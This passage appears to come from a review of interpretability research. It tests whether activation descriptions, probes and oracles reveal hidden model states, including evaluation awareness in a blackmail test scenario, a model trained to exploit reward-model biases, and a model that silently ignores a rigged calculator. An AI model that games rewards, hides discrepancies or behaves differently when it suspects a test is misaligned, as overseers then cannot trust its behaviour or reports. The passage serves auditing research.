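None of the checks shows that 26 per cent is the right figure, and it depends on how many points are sampled. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, sampling 50 points per transcript would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The tool also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model's own reasoning revealed that it suspected a test, and even activations right next to an explicit remark about being tested showed no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only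 to compare sets of transcripts.

### A reply in Russian

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. Text descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In the five such transcripts they examined, each with a different reply language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

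This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some of the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is their best-supported finding because the confirmation came from outside the model, though retraining without those examples would have tested the cause more directly.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, doubt that anyone needed the activations to think of this explanation. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models, which Anthropic had trained before it published the explanation, and asked for five likely causes. Opus 4.1 listed faulty data of this kind among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The researchers knew the answer when they wrote their description of the behaviour, which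 may have made it easier to guess. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to investigate, whereas the text descriptions of the activations pointed to a persistent assumption about the user's native language.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. The researchers also used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graph supported this interpretation, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy,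 not that it had planned to deceive.

### Details that were never there

Many descriptions contain false statements. One description of an activation from a rhyme about a carrot included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, referred to a chronicle by name, although the passage did not mention it.

The researchers found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to identify individual false claims. False claims did not become rarer with training. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

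These rules come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. They may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor wants. Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate with a short final stage of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. But they told Opus to ignore claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. When they used the penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

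### Whether the description adds anything to the text

An auditor usually has the text the model was processing, so a description of the model's activations is useful only if it reveals something a careful reader would miss. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) defines *privileged* information as information someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. The study tested two earlier methods of turning activations into words. In one, a language model learns to answer questions about activations. In the other, called Patchscopes, researchers insert an activation into a model that has had no special training.

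The questions, such as which currency a country uses, were of a kind that earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader answered 64 per cent correctly and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same Llama model also scored 64 per cent when given only the text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave better results than either method. Good scores on these questions are therefore no evidence that a reader has extracted anything from the activations beyond what the text contains.

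Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, so that it learned facts the reader had not. When the names and the facts were both pure fantasy, neither method got any answers right. In another version, they used realistic names but shuffled the facts, so that a name could no longer be used to predict a person's country or favourite food. The readers' answers fitted the stereotypes better than they fitted what the target had learned.

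Finally, they trained the reader on the fantasy facts. The trained method averaged 24 per cent correct when the target had also been trained on the facts, and 27 per cent when it had not. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would score at least 10 per cent. The reader was evidently answering from its own training, since it did no worse when the activations could not have contained the answer.

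The verbaliser in Anthropic's tool starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it has nearly all the same knowledge. This makes it hard to tell whether a statement comes from the activation or from the verbaliser's own knowledge. In the measurements of test recognition, the description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as a sign that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. But the activation might have contained only the details of a coding problem, from which the verbaliser inferred the benchmark's name using its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could infer things that go beyond the activation, but they think this is less likely than if they asked the model about the whole transcript, because the verbaliser sees one activation at a time.

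The model that Anthropic trained to exploit the mistakes of reward models provides better evidence that descriptions can go beyond the text. Auditing agents that had the tool, but not the training data, discovered this between 12 and 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. Typically, the model would add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions would identify this as a known bias of reward models, though nothing in the conversation suggested it. But the researchers read activations from the layer where earlier work had located this concept. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

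Whether a description adds anything also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations seem to contain information that it cannot report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate using the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with either the text or the descriptions.

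An auditor of Qwen3-8B would therefore do better to give the text to Opus. An auditor of a company's best model may have no stronger model to read the text. Descriptions of the activations could then be more useful, but they are also hardest to check in that situation.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading activations helps to explain ordinary behaviour that nobody planted in the model. In their leading example, a user asks Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum, that multiplies a random fraction by one number, rounds down and adds another. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gives the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 replies. The script calls the inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b",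 only 1 reply in 30 was wrong. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma's replies evidently depended more on the names than on the arithmetic.

That explanation came entirely from black-box experiments. The researchers automated the process by having Claude Opus 4.6 pick out surprising behaviour in replies to mostly real user prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. They turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because Opus had chosen those edits to test.

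A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one tool up to five times: an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations), a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Scores use the same scale as for the pneumonia models, where guessing scores 0.5.

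| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings.

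The predictor made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Nothing in the descriptions distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake even if the user added that the chatbot must answer in natural language.

In another case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Overall, descriptions made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on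 false ones.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The predictor saw a description that did so for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could already see in the transcript.

### How far the null result reaches

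The predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and altering the activations would nearly reveal it. Their result therefore covers only the part of white-box access that involves reading activations. In the modular addition network, the strongest evidence about the mechanism came from interventions that removed parts of the computation to see what stopped working.

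Reading activations might not be enough because they record one run, while a claim about an edit concerns another run that has not happened. For example, the two-neuron network's final activations for 3 and 5 are (2, 0), which do not show what it would answer for 5 and 3. The weights do show this, because they determine the network's response to every input. A language model's activations may still contain clues, as the MiniLM case suggests. But Bazzani and Mossing had a similar experience when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor better designs improved the results after the first 100 rounds.

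The choice of behaviours also favoured predicting from the transcript. The researchers kept only cases they could explain by editing the prompt, so the predictor could always see the cause. In AuditBench and similar tests on planted behaviours, the cause is usually missing from the conversation, and an activation reader can help by finding something that doesn't belong there. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the tools' failure on questions with available answers is a bad sign for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved differently because it recognised a test without saying so. This failure is a reason not to rely on the tools alone for such questions, but it does not show that they would fail there too, because the transcript may offer much less help.

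Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The tools could also improve. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four activation oracles on models with a secret word. The oracles named the word in 17 to 65 per cent of cases, and their stated confidence did not indicate which answers were right. One oracle gave both a right answer and a wrong one with 100 per cent confidence. All four were more accurate when they had to choose from a list of 20 words. An auditor with a short list of suspicions may therefore get more from these tools than one who asks an open question.

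### Information that a model has and information that it uses

A description of an activation, like a probe's reading, can be true and still be irrelevant to what the model does. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared probes with behaviour in 11 models. Manek tested whether a probe could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and also asked each model to classify the prompts. Guessing would score 0.5 or 50 per cent.

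| Model | Probe's score | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The model with the best probe score answered no better than chance. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because Manek reports the probe from whichever layer scored highest on the same prompts, and the Llama model gave a usable answer only 60 per cent of the time. Even so, nobody could have predicted the models' answers from the probes.

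Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. When they reworded prompts so that models did worse than chance at recognising tests, probes still scored above 0.98. Steering activations at several layers changed the models' results on three tasks, while random changes of the same kind did not, so at least part of the signal can influence behaviour. Some models also seemed to recognise only the format of a test. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary examples and 0.508 on a set in which real requests could look like benchmark questions and tests could look like casual messages.

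*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a way to separate the two kinds of information by comparing the sparse autoencoder features that matter for a probe with those that matter for the model. Removing features that mattered for both often changed the model's output. Removing features that mattered only for the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions to test whether the model used the information in them. They gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions that mentioned a reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activations at a single point,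 it gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the model was using the information about the reward. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and it did not appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

### When an activation represents something

Philosophers have tried to say what a state needs, beyond containing information, to represent something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats the traditional example of smoke, which carries information about fire. If carrying information were enough, a successful probe would settle whether a model's activations represent something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses stricter conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for language models in 2023: a pattern of activations must carry information about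 something, the model must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the thing.

Neuron A in the trained two-neuron network meets all three conditions for representing "the second number is larger". Its value carries that information, setting it to zero can remove the network's answer, and for some near-ties both its value and the answer are wrong. A probe could also detect that the two numbers differ by more than 1, but this fails the condition of use because the network doesn't use that information. *Representation in large language models* leaves out the condition about misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

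Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside models because the usual ways of measuring them from outside do not work. Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to say what they really think, but a model has no use for the money. They also thought that models could act in too few ways to reveal their beliefs, which is less true now that models carry out long tasks with tools. They propose four standards for belief, which an internal state can meet to different degrees. The state should be accurate about things the model is in a position to know, cohere with the model's other belief-like states, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

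By these standards, the evidence that Opus 4.6 believed the blackmail scenario was a test is incomplete. The descriptions mention tests more often in test transcripts than in real ones, which is some evidence that they are accurate. But coherence would require, for example, that the model not also represent Kyle as a real person it could harm.

Uniformity across prompts is doubtful, at least for simpler tools and other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict when a model built for such research would produce a marker. One probe scored 0.931 on one set of prompts, but its median over four sets was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The steering experiments with Opus 4.6 measured whether references to a test became more or less common. To show that the model uses the signal, researchers would also have to show that suppressing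 it changes how the model treats Kyle.
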